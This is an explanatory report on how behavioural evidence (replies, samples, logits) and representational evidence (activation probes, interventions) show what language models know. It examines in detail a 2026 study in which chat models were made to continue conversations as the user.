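# What language models know and what they write: behavioural versus representational evidence

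## What could it mean for a language model to know something it does not say?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and everyday chat assistants run on such models. Most tests of a model grade its written answers to questions. Researchers can also record the many thousands of intermediate numbers the network computes for each word and check whether the right answer can be recovered from them. Sometimes a simple classifier can pick out the right answer from these numbers even though the model writes a wrong one. Researchers often say that in such cases the model knows more than it shows. That phrase covers several different findings, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

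### From a prompt to a reply

Take the prompt "Is 91 a prime number? Answer YES or NO." (The right answer is NO, since 91 is 7 times 13.) The software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions to every token's vector. An attention block adds information from the tokens up to that point, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a further computation on the vector itself:

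h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state after layer ℓ. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole prompt. The next token the model writes depends on the hidden state at that position.

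After the final layer, the model rescales that hidden state and multiplies it by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose YES has a logit of 6, NO has 4, and everything else lies far below. The logit margin between the two answers is 2. At temperature 1, YES then has a probability of 0.88 and NO 0.12.

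Greedy decoding, which papers label temperature 0, always takes the most probable token, so the reply is YES every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about 12 replies in 100 would be NO. At temperature 0.5, about 2 in 100 would be. For longer replies, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. As Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out*, choosing the most probable token at each step can therefore lead to a wrong answer even when the model gives a correct answer a higher overall probability.

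### Training and the chat format

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, becoming a base model that continues documents. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are a common kind of text. After further training, called post-training, a model answers that the capital is Paris. Post-training usually starts with example conversations (instruction fine-tuning), followed by training on people's preferences between answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

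A language model processes a conversation as one long string of tokens. Special tokens called role headers mark whether each turn belongs to the system (which gives background instructions), the user or the assistant. To get a reply, the software adds an assistant header at the end and lets the model continue. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) added a user header instead, to make chat models write the user's next message. Instruction fine-tuning, however, does not directly train the model to write the user's part. It measures prediction error in the same way as pretraining but, as Lambert explains, leaves out the user's tokens.

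### Two kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs: one reply, many sampled replies, or the probabilities it gives to tokens. Representational evidence comes from the model's internal activations, which researchers decode or change.

The usual tool for decoding is the activation probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure. A researcher runs a trained model on labelled inputs, stores the hidden states from some layer, and trains a separate classifier to predict the labels from them. For prime numbers, the inputs would be questions about many different numbers, with label 1 for the primes, and the researcher would keep some numbers back to test the classifier on. The classifier is often a logistic regression:

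P(label = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The vector w has one weight for each number in the hidden state h, and b is an offset. Training adjusts w and b but does not change the language model.

A similar formula describes the model's own answer. Let u be the difference between the unembedding weights of YES and NO, and let h be the final hidden state after rescaling. The logit margin is then m = u·h. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, use this to show that a forced choice between the two words is the sign of m. The model's answer is therefore also a linear classification of a hidden state, with direction u and a threshold of zero. A probe can disagree with that answer because it has its own direction and threshold, which the researcher fits to the correct labels, and it may use an earlier layer. *Learning to Read Out*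 (2026) documents a case from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open research model. At an early stage, a probe could recover from the hidden states whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, before the model's output expressed it.

The word "probe" can confuse readers of this literature because papers use it in different senses. Shekkizhar and colleagues use it for their user-turn test, which examines only generated text, while Villuri and colleagues use it for a classifier on hidden states. The rest of this report uses "probe" only for activation probes and calls a test that judges generated text an output test.

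Probes and logit margins both produce scores, and researchers often summarise the quality of these scores by their AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If two primes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-primes score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged but can change decisions that depend on whether a score is above zero. A model can therefore answer YES to every question, and get exactly half of a balanced test right, while its margins rank the true cases above the false ones almost perfectly.

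### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports that a model knows more than it says might mean any of these:

- The information is decodable: a probe can recover it from the hidden states.
- The model uses the information: it makes a difference to what the model goes on to compute or write.
- The model can express it: there is some prompt under which the model writes it.
- The model expresses it by default, when someone asks in the ordinary way with the ordinary settings.

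Decodability does not establish use. The probe and the model come from separate training runs, and as Belinkov stresses, a successful probe shows a correlation between hidden states and a property, which the model's predictions may or may not depend on. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw a parallel with neuroscience. The category of an object that a person sees is decodable from broad parts of the visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. Evidence of use normally requires an intervention: remove or change the information and see whether later computations change as expected. (Whether a probe's success is genuine in the first place is a further matter, for which researchers have developed separate controls.)

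Information can also affect a model's scores without showing in its answers. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a minimal example. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the final hidden state equal Z. The model assigns a score of 0 to the answer "0" and a score of Z − 2, which is either −2 or −1, to the answer "1". Since "0" always scores higher, the model always chooses it, but anyone who can see the score for "1" can work out Z.

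Language models can often express much more than they do by default. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered YES all 1,200 times, although the right answer was NO in half the cases. With four worked examples in the prompt, it got about 81% right. It reached 90% when it could write out its reasoning first, but the written steps may add computation, so this result does not show that the answer was already in the model when it replied immediately.

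It is safer to infer what a model's hidden states contain from its answers than the reverse. If a model's one-word answers are right more often than chance over many questions, its final hidden states must carry information about the right answers, because the model computes its logits from those states alone. Ravulapalli and Chadha express this as an inequality, H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ), where H is an ideal observer's remaining uncertainty about the correct answer Z, given the hidden state R, the logits S or the model's top answer Ẑ. An observer who sees only the logits is at least as uncertain as one who sees the hidden state, and an observer who sees only the top answer is at least as uncertain as one who sees the logits. A real probe is not an ideal observer and can miss information that the hidden states contain.

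### "Knows" as a matter of degree

In most of these experiments, and in the discussion below, knowledge is a matter of degree and is defined by how it is measured. Gekhman and colleagues offer the most explicit definition. For each question, they collect correct answers and plausible wrong ones, then score every answer using information from the model. The degree of knowledge is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Scores that use only token probabilities measure external knowledge, and scores that use hidden states measure internal knowledge. The definition is related to AUC and puts the two kinds of evidence on the same scale.

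Villuri and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which a model knows a fact to the degree that a linear classifier can predict the fact from a hidden state, and expresses it to the degree that the model's answer predicts it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), which studies questions about cause and effect, uses a stricter definition of "encode". A linear readout must recover the right answer, and must recover the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the causal direction. Control directions must do no better than chance.

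Philosophers have older and more demanding ideas of what it takes to believe or know something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts two main views. For representationalists, a person who learns that garden snails are hermaphrodites stores a representation of that fact for recall and reasoning. For dispositionalists, belief is a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, so someone who would assent to the claim, show surprise if it turned out false, and act as though it were true believes it, whatever is going on inside. A standard difficulty for this second view is someone who hides a belief, such as a Muscovite in 1937 who privately condemned Stalin's purges but kept quiet. A successful probe would not be enough to show belief even for representationalists, since they also require the representation to play the right role in thought and action. Budding (2025),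 in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a middle position, "tacit knowledge", on which a network has no explicit rule but does have an internal structure that causes the behaviour the rule describes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) stays closer to the behavioural view, attributing beliefs in purely predictive terms and leaving open whether a particular internal state must underlie them. The experiments do not depend on resolving this dispute, which the graded measures leave open.

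### Five levels of access

How much a tester can find out depends on how much of the model the tester can see. From least to most access:

1. One greedy reply. This is what most benchmarks score.
2. Many sampled replies. These show what else the model is liable to write. Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question in addition to the greedy one, with diminishing returns: for one model's answers about the authors of books, the last 200 samples added only 0.003 to the probability that the samples covered.
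3. Token probabilities or logits. These give the model's preferences directly, including for answers too rare to turn up in any practical number of samples.
4. Hidden states, from which a researcher can train probes.
5. Interventions on hidden states, in which a researcher changes the activations partway through and lets the model continue.

The first three levels give behavioural evidence, and the last two give representational evidence. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a paper on outside testing of AI systems, divides access differently. It classes replies as black-box access and groups token probabilities with limited access to activations as grey-box access.

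The prime-number question shows how the levels can disagree. The figures here are invented and describe a model that answers YES for both 97, which is prime, and 91, which is not.

| What the tester looks at | 97 (prime) | 91 (not prime) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy reply | YES | YES |
| NOs in 1,000 samples at temperature 1 | about 7 | about 119 |
| Logit margin, YES minus NO | +5 | +2 |
| Probe's probability of "prime" | 0.97 | 0.04 |
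| Reply after a push towards "not prime" | NO | NO |

On greedy replies alone, the model seems unable to tell the numbers apart. The samples show a difference. Now add ten to both margins. Their order is the same, but 1,000 samples for 91 would almost certainly contain no NO at all, and only someone with the logits could still see that the model favours YES less strongly for 91. If both margins were instead exactly +5, the logits for YES and NO would show no difference either, and the probe would be the only sign of one. And if the push in the last row left both replies at YES, the tester would have decodable information and no evidence that the model uses it in answering. (Two numbers prove nothing, and a real test would need hundreds.)

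Real models show the same pattern. For the small Qwen model that always answered YES, Villuri and colleagues report an AUC of 0.887 for the logit margin and 0.964 for a probe, on the same questions where its written answers were no better than chance. Interventions can also have large effects. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B lists that paired items with tasks, then asked for one item's task. The fully trained model got 271 of these questions wrong. Pushing its hidden states towards the answer that a probe had decoded corrected 174 of the errors, while a push of the same size in a random direction corrected 21. Changing the state in the decoded direction can therefore change the answer, but the experiment does not show whether the model relies on that direction when nobody intervenes.

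## What does a chat model write when it must continue as the user?

Shekkizhar and colleagues had 11 chat models answer questions and then continue writing under a user header. They counted how often the new text reacted to the conversation. With greedy decoding, it rarely did. Some models repeated the question, and others repeated the answer or went back to planning it.

### How the test works

A test item starts with a question q, for instance a school arithmetic problem. The model M writes an answer a under the assistant header, as it would in ordinary use. The software adds that answer to the conversation, appends a user header, and has the same model continue with the same weights. The result is the generated user turn u:

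u = M([q; a])

Here [q; a] is the conversation so far. A user replying at this point might question a step, point out a mistake or ask for a shorter version. The prompt contains no instruction to imagine such a user, so the header is the model's only cue that the speaker has changed. Standard chat templates do not allow the model to generate a user turn, so the researchers had to modify them.

The model writes the user turn in two settings. In the self-generated setting, it responds to its own answer, a = M(q). In the held-out setting, the researchers remove the last user turn from an existing multi-turn conversation and have the model write a replacement, so it responds to an answer from that conversation rather than its own.

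Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already used this role switch in *Magpie*. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only a user header, and the model wrote a plausible user request. They collected 4 million such requests, with answers, as training data. For longer conversations they appended a second user header after the model's answer, which is the same operation as M([q; a]). The models, especially the one with 8 billion parameters, occasionally left the user's role at that point, so Xu and colleagues added a system prompt to keep them in it. Shekkizhar and colleagues added no such prompt because they wanted to see the default behaviour.

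### Who decides whether a turn is a reaction

A generated turn counts as a genuine follow-up if it refers to, reacts to or builds on specific content in the conversation. Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, reads q, a and u, then returns a short rationale, a descriptive label and a yes-or-no verdict. The genuine follow-up rate is the share of generated turns that receive a yes.

Each turn gets one of eight labels. Seven are for turns that restate the previous prompt, restate the assistant's answer, pose a new task, plan a reply, contain malformed text, are too short to mean anything, or are plausible follow-ups, and the eighth is "other".

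To check the judge, the researchers sent packets of 100 examples to fellow AI researchers and got five completed packets back. The annotators did not know which model had written a turn or what any judge had decided. Pooled over the packets, gpt-5.4-mini gave the same verdict as the humans 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.726. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

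where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected if both sides gave their verdicts at random, each with its usual frequency of yes and no. The two reported figures imply a p_e of about 65%, so the judge did a good deal better than chance. It is harder to say how close it came to the best possible score, because Shekkizhar and colleagues did not measure how well the annotators agreed with one another. Agreement on the eight labels was much weaker, at 58.5% (κ = 0.481).

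The measured rates depend heavily on the judge. An earlier judge, the smaller gpt-5.4-nano, matched the humans only 73.0% of the time (κ = 0.311) and tended to accept too many turns as genuine. On 965 examples that included many difficult ones, nano accepted 37.9% as genuine, mini 22.4% and the full-size gpt-5.4 18.1%. Using mini to rejudge all 7,815 turns from the held-out conversations lowered the overall rate from 26.6% to 18.5%. Most of the drop came from the gpt-oss models and GLM-4.7, while the Qwen rates held steady or rose slightly. The rate for gpt-oss-120b fell from 21.2% to 4.8% on one dataset and from 43.0% to 16.1% on the other. The paper's main tables use mini. On the packets built from hard cases, mini agreed with the humans more often than the full gpt-5.4 did (87.0% against 77.0%), so a larger judge is not necessarily better.

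### Better answers without more follow-ups

All 11 models have openly available weights. Eight belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and range from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. The others are OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and GLM-4.7 from the Chinese company Z.ai. In names such as 397B-A17B, the second figure is the number of parameters active for each token, in billions.

The self-generated setting used five benchmarks whose answers a program can check. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths problems. IFEval (541 prompts) and IFBench (300) test whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. The GPQA main set (448 questions) and the harder Diamond set (198) contain expert-level science questions.

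The table gives results for the Qwen family, in per cent, at temperatures (T) of 0 and 1.

| Qwen3.5 model | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-up, GSM8K, T = 0 | T = 1 | Follow-up, GPQA Diamond, T = 0 | T = 1 | Follow-up, IFBench, T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 0.5 | 16.2 | 3.0 | 27.7 |
| 2B | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0.7 | 21.7 |
| 4B | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
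| 9B | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 19.7 | 2.0 | 36.0 |
| 27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 | 35.9 | 1.0 | 30.7 |
| 35B-A3B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| 122B-A10B | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 25.3 |
| 397B-A17B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 43.7 |

Accuracy on GSM8K rises from 41.6% for the smallest model to 96.8% for the largest. The greedy follow-up rate on the same problems never exceeds 1%, and it is highest for the smallest model. Some models have higher rates on other datasets. The 9B model reacts to the conversation in 13.1% of GPQA Diamond cases and 14.7% of GPQA main cases, and the 397B model does so in about 10% of cases on both instruction-following sets.

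The other families also answer GSM8K accurately but write almost no follow-ups under greedy decoding. gpt-oss-20b has 93.9% accuracy and a 1.4% follow-up rate, gpt-oss-120b has 95.8% and 0.0%, and GLM-4.7 has 95.3% and 1.2%. On GPQA Diamond, the gpt-oss models answer only 61% to 67% of the questions correctly but have follow-up rates of 17% to 21%, while Qwen3.5-397B answers 86.1% correctly and has a follow-up rate of 0.5%.

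Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that interaction awareness, their name for a model's grasp of how a user would react, is decoupled from task accuracy. The greedy results are a weak test of that, since most of the rates are so close to zero that there is little variation for accuracy to explain. The sampled rates vary more and still support the conclusion. Across the eight Qwen models, the rank correlation between GSM8K accuracy and the follow-up rate at T = 1 works out at about 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. (With eight models, a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed.)

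The greedy rates for the two gpt-oss models on GPQA Diamond are uncertain because two tables in the paper disagree. The comparison across families gives 20.7% for gpt-oss-20b and 16.7% for gpt-oss-120b, while the table of perturbation tests, which repeats the greedy rates as a baseline, gives 1.0% and 20.7%. The current version of the paper still contains both pairs, without an explanation. A single typing error could not account for all the differences, because the IFBench baselines also disagree. There, gpt-oss-120b has 3.3% in one table and 1.3% in the other, and GLM-4.7 has 1.3% and 4.7%. Separate runs or verdicts from different judges might explain the differences. On GPQA Diamond, the discrepancy is small for gpt-oss-120b, but gpt-oss-20b reacts in about one case in five according to the first table and one in a hundred according to the second.

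### Sampling brings out follow-ups, but not everywhere

Shekkizhar and colleagues also sampled at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, drawing one continuation for each item. Qwen3.5-27B's rate on GSM8K rose from 0.0% to 0.1%, 4.5% and 22.0% at these respective temperatures. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 1.5% to 35.9%. GLM-4.7 reached 15.2% on GSM8K and 35.4% on GPQA Diamond at the highest temperature.

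If no other sampling filter was in place, the 22.0% for Qwen3.5-27B at temperature 1 estimates the average probability the model assigns to user turns that the judge would accept. The researchers call interaction awareness "latent" in such cases, meaning that the model's distribution includes follow-ups but they are not its most likely output.

Raising the temperature does not always increase the follow-up rate. The 0.8B model peaked at 32.3% on GPQA Diamond at temperature 0.7 and fell to 16.2% at 1.0. The gpt-oss models vary the most across benchmarks. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-120b stayed at 0.1% (about one turn in 1,319) even at temperature 1. Both gpt-oss models remained below 4% on IFBench at every temperature, but gpt-oss-20b reached 47% on GPQA Diamond. Shekkizhar and colleagues infer that these models have not learned to produce follow-ups to maths and IFBench answers "at any probability",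 but one draw per item is not enough to establish that.

Model size is a poor predictor here too. At temperature 1, the largest Qwen model has the highest rate on IFBench, 43.7%, but the 9B model gets 36.0% and the 0.8B model 27.7%. On all three datasets in the sweep, the 35B and 122B models, which activate only 3 and 10 billion parameters per token, do worse than the 27B model, which uses all of its parameters.

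### What the models write instead

Each family has its own typical failure. The following shares come from the greedy runs on all five benchmarks, in per cent.

| Label | Qwen3.5 | gpt-oss | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the previous prompt | 78.5 | 11.9 | 20.2 |
| Restates the assistant's answer | 0.0 | 70.2 | 23.0 |
| Plans a reply | 0.4 | 6.8 | 43.0 |
| Too short to mean anything | 16.6 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
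| Malformed text | 0.8 | 1.0 | 10.8 |
| New task | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Plausible follow-up | 2.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

Nearly half the items come from GSM8K, so these shares lean towards what models do after a maths answer. Despite its heading, the Qwen column covers only two of the eight models, because it contains 5,612 turns, twice the 2,806 items in the five benchmarks.

The most common failure is repeating the original prompt. In one example, the problem begins "John arm wrestles 20 people. He beats 80%" and asks how many people John lost to. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 4, then repeated the prompt character for character under the user header. It copied the prompt this way on every GSM8K problem. The largest Qwen model often writes a single token or nothing at all instead.

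In the example from gpt-oss-120b, the model correctly answered 3 to a problem about how many bolts of fibre a robe takes. The user turn it then wrote opened with the marker that gpt-oss uses for private reasoning and checked the format of the finished answer against the prompt's instructions: "at most 6 short steps, we have 3 steps, fine". The judge labelled this as restating the answer, though it looks at least as much like planning. People and the judge agreed on labels only 58.5% of the time, so the exact split between these two categories deserves little weight. The example still shows the model continuing as the assistant under a user header.

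GLM-4.7 does this more obviously. After writing a résumé for a school leaver, it began the user's next turn with "Here's a thinking process that leads to the suggested resume" and continued with a numbered analysis of the request.

Genuine follow-ups are usually short and specific. GLM-4.7 wrote two versions of a cover letter and then, as the user, complained: "The concise version is too long. Please shorten it further." After an astrophysics answer, Qwen3.5-9B asked how the assistant got a distance that the original question didn't state. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both answered one GPQA chemistry question correctly. Continuing as the user, the 9B model cited the reaction conditions to challenge the assistant's account of a reagent, while the 27B model copied the prompt.

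Another published example raises a doubt about the gpt-oss rates. The assistant had been deciding which of several compounds were chiral (different from their own mirror images) and had left part of the problem unresolved. Under the user header, gpt-oss-120b reopened its private-reasoning channel and worked on one more molecule. It wrote "We need to decide if" the compound is chiral, then considered the shape of the ring. The judge accepted this as genuine because it builds on specific content in the conversation. But by the researchers' own definition, text that continues the assistant's response under the user role should fail, and it is hard to read this passage as a user's message. If many of the accepted gpt-oss turns on GPQA are like this one, the family's lead there partly reflects the models continuing the assistant's unfinished reasoning.

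### Changing the answer to see whether the user turn changes

If the follow-up rate measures a reaction to the answer, changing the answer should change the rate. In the first test, Shekkizhar and colleagues cut a quarter of the tokens or 25 tokens, whichever was more, from the end of each answer. A user who receives an incomplete answer would be expected to ask for the rest. GLM-4.7 had produced planning text after one complete arithmetic answer, but when that answer was cut off in the middle of a step, it wrote "Complete your answer."

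For GLM-4.7, truncation raised the rate from 1.0% to 55.0% on GSM8K and from 2.0% to 39.4% on GPQA Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate rose from 0.0% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.7% to 65.7% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3.5-27B's rate stayed flat on both. Whether truncation raised gpt-oss-20b's rate on GPQA Diamond depends on which of the conflicting baselines is correct. Its rate with truncated answers was 18.7%, well above the 1.0% baseline in one table but slightly below the 20.7% in the other.

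The second test kept the full answer and added a general question at the end, such as "What do you think?" GLM-4.7 had previously produced planning text after a poem about a eucalyptus tree. With the question added, it replied, "The poem is great, but I requested at least 350 words." The effect on IFBench varied widely between models.

| Model | Follow-up rate before | Follow-up rate with question | User turns whose text changed |
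|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.7% | 4.7% | 40.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% | 6.0% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.3% | 25.7% | 99.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7% | 5.0% | 99.0% |

The last column helps distinguish the kinds of failure. Nearly every GLM-4.7 turn changed when the question was added, so the model's output depends on how the answer ends, but almost none of those changes turned a failure into a follow-up. Qwen3.5-27B usually wrote exactly the same text with or without the question.

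These tests are good evidence that the metric responds to the answer in gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7. They are less convincing for the Qwen models, which make up most of the study and whose results barely changed. Truncation may also inflate the gpt-oss figures, because the model may just finish an answer that was cut off in the middle. In the chirality example, the judge accepted a turn that did much the same.

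### Conversations with several turns

Follow-ups are more common in the held-out setting. It uses 1,470 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and a small part of a dataset called CoVal, which the paper spells Coval. Qwen3.5-2B, which almost never produces a follow-up on the five benchmarks under greedy decoding, does so in 36.7% of the HealthBench conversations and 19.4% of the Coval ones. (The researchers put the Coval subset at 100 conversations, but the percentages and the totals in their judge comparison fit 93.)

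The paper gives the held-out rates as 19% to 48%, but after its own change of judge, gpt-oss-120b gets 4.8% on HealthBench and 16.1% on Coval, both below that range. The model's HealthBench rate is well below its GPQA Diamond rate, whichever of the two tables is right.

Shekkizhar and colleagues' description of these as real conversations with human follow-ups needs qualifying. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, a language-model pipeline generated most of the HealthBench conversations. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) call the prompts in *CoVal* synthetic and attribute them to "a hypothetical user". The people in their study ranked and criticised the replies. Some of the missing turns are also easy to supply. In one CoVal conversation, the user says hello, the assistant offers its help, and the last user turn asks whether people should stop eating beef.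 With that turn removed, the model only has to respond to an offer of help.

The held-out conversations differ from the benchmarks in several ways. They are about health and contested values, which leave the user more to discuss than a benchmark answer such as "Answer: 4". The model being tested did not write the assistant's turn. An earlier user turn may also give the model an example of how this user replies. The higher rates show that the same models can write as the user in a suitable context, but we cannot tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

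### Training a small model to collaborate

Finally, the researchers asked whether training could raise the rate. They followed the method of *CollabLLM*, a 2025 framework from Shirley Wu and colleagues, who argue that models usually learn from rewards for the next reply alone, so they tend to answer vague requests passively. The framework simulates how the conversation would continue after a reply and rewards the reply for its estimated contribution to the whole conversation.

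Shekkizhar and colleagues applied this to Qwen3.5-2B. They expanded 200 difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, into about 5,000 example conversations of around five turns each. They trained one version of the model by supervised fine-tuning, counting only the assistant's turns towards the training error, and a second by reinforcement learning from simulated conversations. Neither version was directly trained to write user turns, and none of the test datasets appeared in the training data.

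| Qwen3.5-2B | GSM8K accuracy | Follow-up, IFBench | Follow-up, GPQA Diamond | Follow-up, HealthBench | Follow-up, Coval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 36.7% | 19.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.3% | 48.0% | 46.0% | 54.4% | 45.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.4% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 46.5% | 29.0% |

(The first row differs slightly from the 2B model's results in the family table, so the researchers evidently ran this model more than once.)

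Supervised fine-tuning raised the follow-up rate on the two benchmarks from almost zero to nearly half. The fine-tuned model also answered over a third fewer GSM8K problems correctly, even though the training data consisted of maths conversations. The researchers suspect that it overfitted to the small training set or forgot earlier skills. Reinforcement learning raised the follow-up rate much less but slightly improved GSM8K accuracy, so a higher follow-up rate does not have to reduce maths accuracy. Its gain on Coval was small, at about nine conversations.

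The result is preliminary, as Shekkizhar and colleagues acknowledge, and it concerns one small model. They did not train a comparison model on the same problems presented as single questions and answers, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from learning to collaborate, how much from seeing conversations in which users reply to answers, and how much from fine-tuning that happened to disrupt the model's tendency to copy the prompt.

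## Do near-zero follow-up rates show that the model does not anticipate the user?

At several points Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude more from these results than that the models rarely write a follow-up. Their stronger conclusion depends on an argument like this:

1. The researchers made a chat model continue as the user after an answer.
2. A model that anticipated how users react would have written a reaction.
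3. The model did not write one.
4. So the model does not anticipate how users react.

The argument is valid, and steps 1 and 3 describe what happened in the experiment, apart from some errors by the judge. Step 2 is an assumption about how an ability would appear in behaviour, and the follow-up rates do not test it. The paper's abstract comes close to stating this assumption when it predicts that the generated turn will be a grounded follow-up if the weights encode interaction awareness. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that every evaluation relies on an assumption of this kind, because reading a score as evidence of a capability presupposes a theory of what the capability is. They want researchers to write that theory down so that others can dispute it.

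### What the paper claims and what it concedes

When the paper defines its test, it claims only that a failed turn shows that training has not led the model to write plausible user reactions, at least as its most likely continuation. Later, it makes stronger claims. It says that models' trouble standing in for users is "rooted in absent interaction awareness". It also says that the weights that solve a task do not encode how a user would react to the solution, adding the qualifier "as measured by our probe", meaning the user-turn test. Finally, it says that a model that fails the test lacks the awareness it would need in richer interactive settings.

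Appendix F of the same paper limits its claims to what the model produces, not everything it knows, because the test measures output and not internal representations. According to the appendix, a model could encode rich conversational structure and still restate the prompt if training gave it no incentive to express that structure under the user role. If that is possible, step 2 may be false, and the argument no longer shows that anticipation is absent.

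If we define interaction awareness as the tendency to write such turns, step 2 is true by definition, but the conclusion then adds nothing to the observation that the model did not write a reaction.

Shekkizhar and colleagues regard the restriction to behaviour as a strength, because whatever matters in deployment must eventually appear in text and a test without instructions shows what training has made the default. This is a reasonable defence. Someone who wants to generate synthetic conversations by adding a user header needs to know that Qwen3.5-27B will copy the prompt, and learning that its hidden states contain a good follow-up would not help.

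However, the defence covers fewer uses than it seems to. A deployed assistant rarely writes the user's turn. If it anticipates users, the effect should mostly show in its answers, for instance when it clears up an ambiguity before anyone asks, and the user-turn test does not score that. Developers who want a model to play a user usually tell it to. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* with several models, including Qwen3.5-9B, one of the 11 in the user-turn study. They gave it a description of what the user wanted and had it hold a multi-turn conversation. In 80.4% of the conversations, it never copied the task description, repeated an earlier user message word for word, or slipped into the assistant's role. Real conversations passed the same check 87.9% of the time.

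So an instruction is enough to keep this model in the user's role most of the time. It still did not sound like a person, since only 2.8% of its conversations fooled at least one of three detectors. The check also doesn't measure whether a message reacts to the previous answer, so the result is not a follow-up rate. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, because it labels the feedback that users give on a chatbot's replies. Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones, and most wrote far more. GPT-5.2, told only to be a human user, averaged 659 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real people. Although these simulated users are unrealistic, they do react to answers.

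### Why a success tells us more than a failure

When GLM-4.7, writing as the user, complained that the concise version of a cover letter was too long, it used information about the answer, which is hard to do by accident. A failure, however, has many possible causes, including an accurate model of users. People who get a correct answer to a maths problem may move on to the next one. In a sample conversation in one of Gul and colleagues' prompts, a user asks several questions about the grocery company Ocado and then asks about the size of the market for Airbnb. Shekkizhar's team counts a new task as a failure, so even if a model predicted this user perfectly, its Airbnb question could be counted as a failure.

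However, that objection explains little of the near-zero follow-up rates, because new tasks made up only about 1% of the greedy turns in each model family. The models mostly copied the question or carried on as the assistant, and users seldom do either.

A reaction is much stronger evidence that a model anticipates users than a failure to react is evidence that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that a model that anticipates users reacts in 30% of cases, and one that doesn't appears to react in 1%, through luck or a judge's mistake. A single reaction is then 30 times as likely from the first model as from the second, but a single failure to react is only about 1.4 times (0.99/0.70) as likely from the second as from the first. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests, where the absence of harmful outputs is informative when harm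 was common enough to be expected.

The failures are not independent, because every problem in GSM8K uses the same chat template and the same bare header. A single habit, such as restarting the conversation whenever a user header appears, could therefore produce failures on all 1,319 problems. If the failures were independent, ten would slightly outweigh one reaction in this example, and 1,319 would be conclusive. As it is, a long run of failures is excellent evidence of the habit but much weaker evidence about what the model could do without it.

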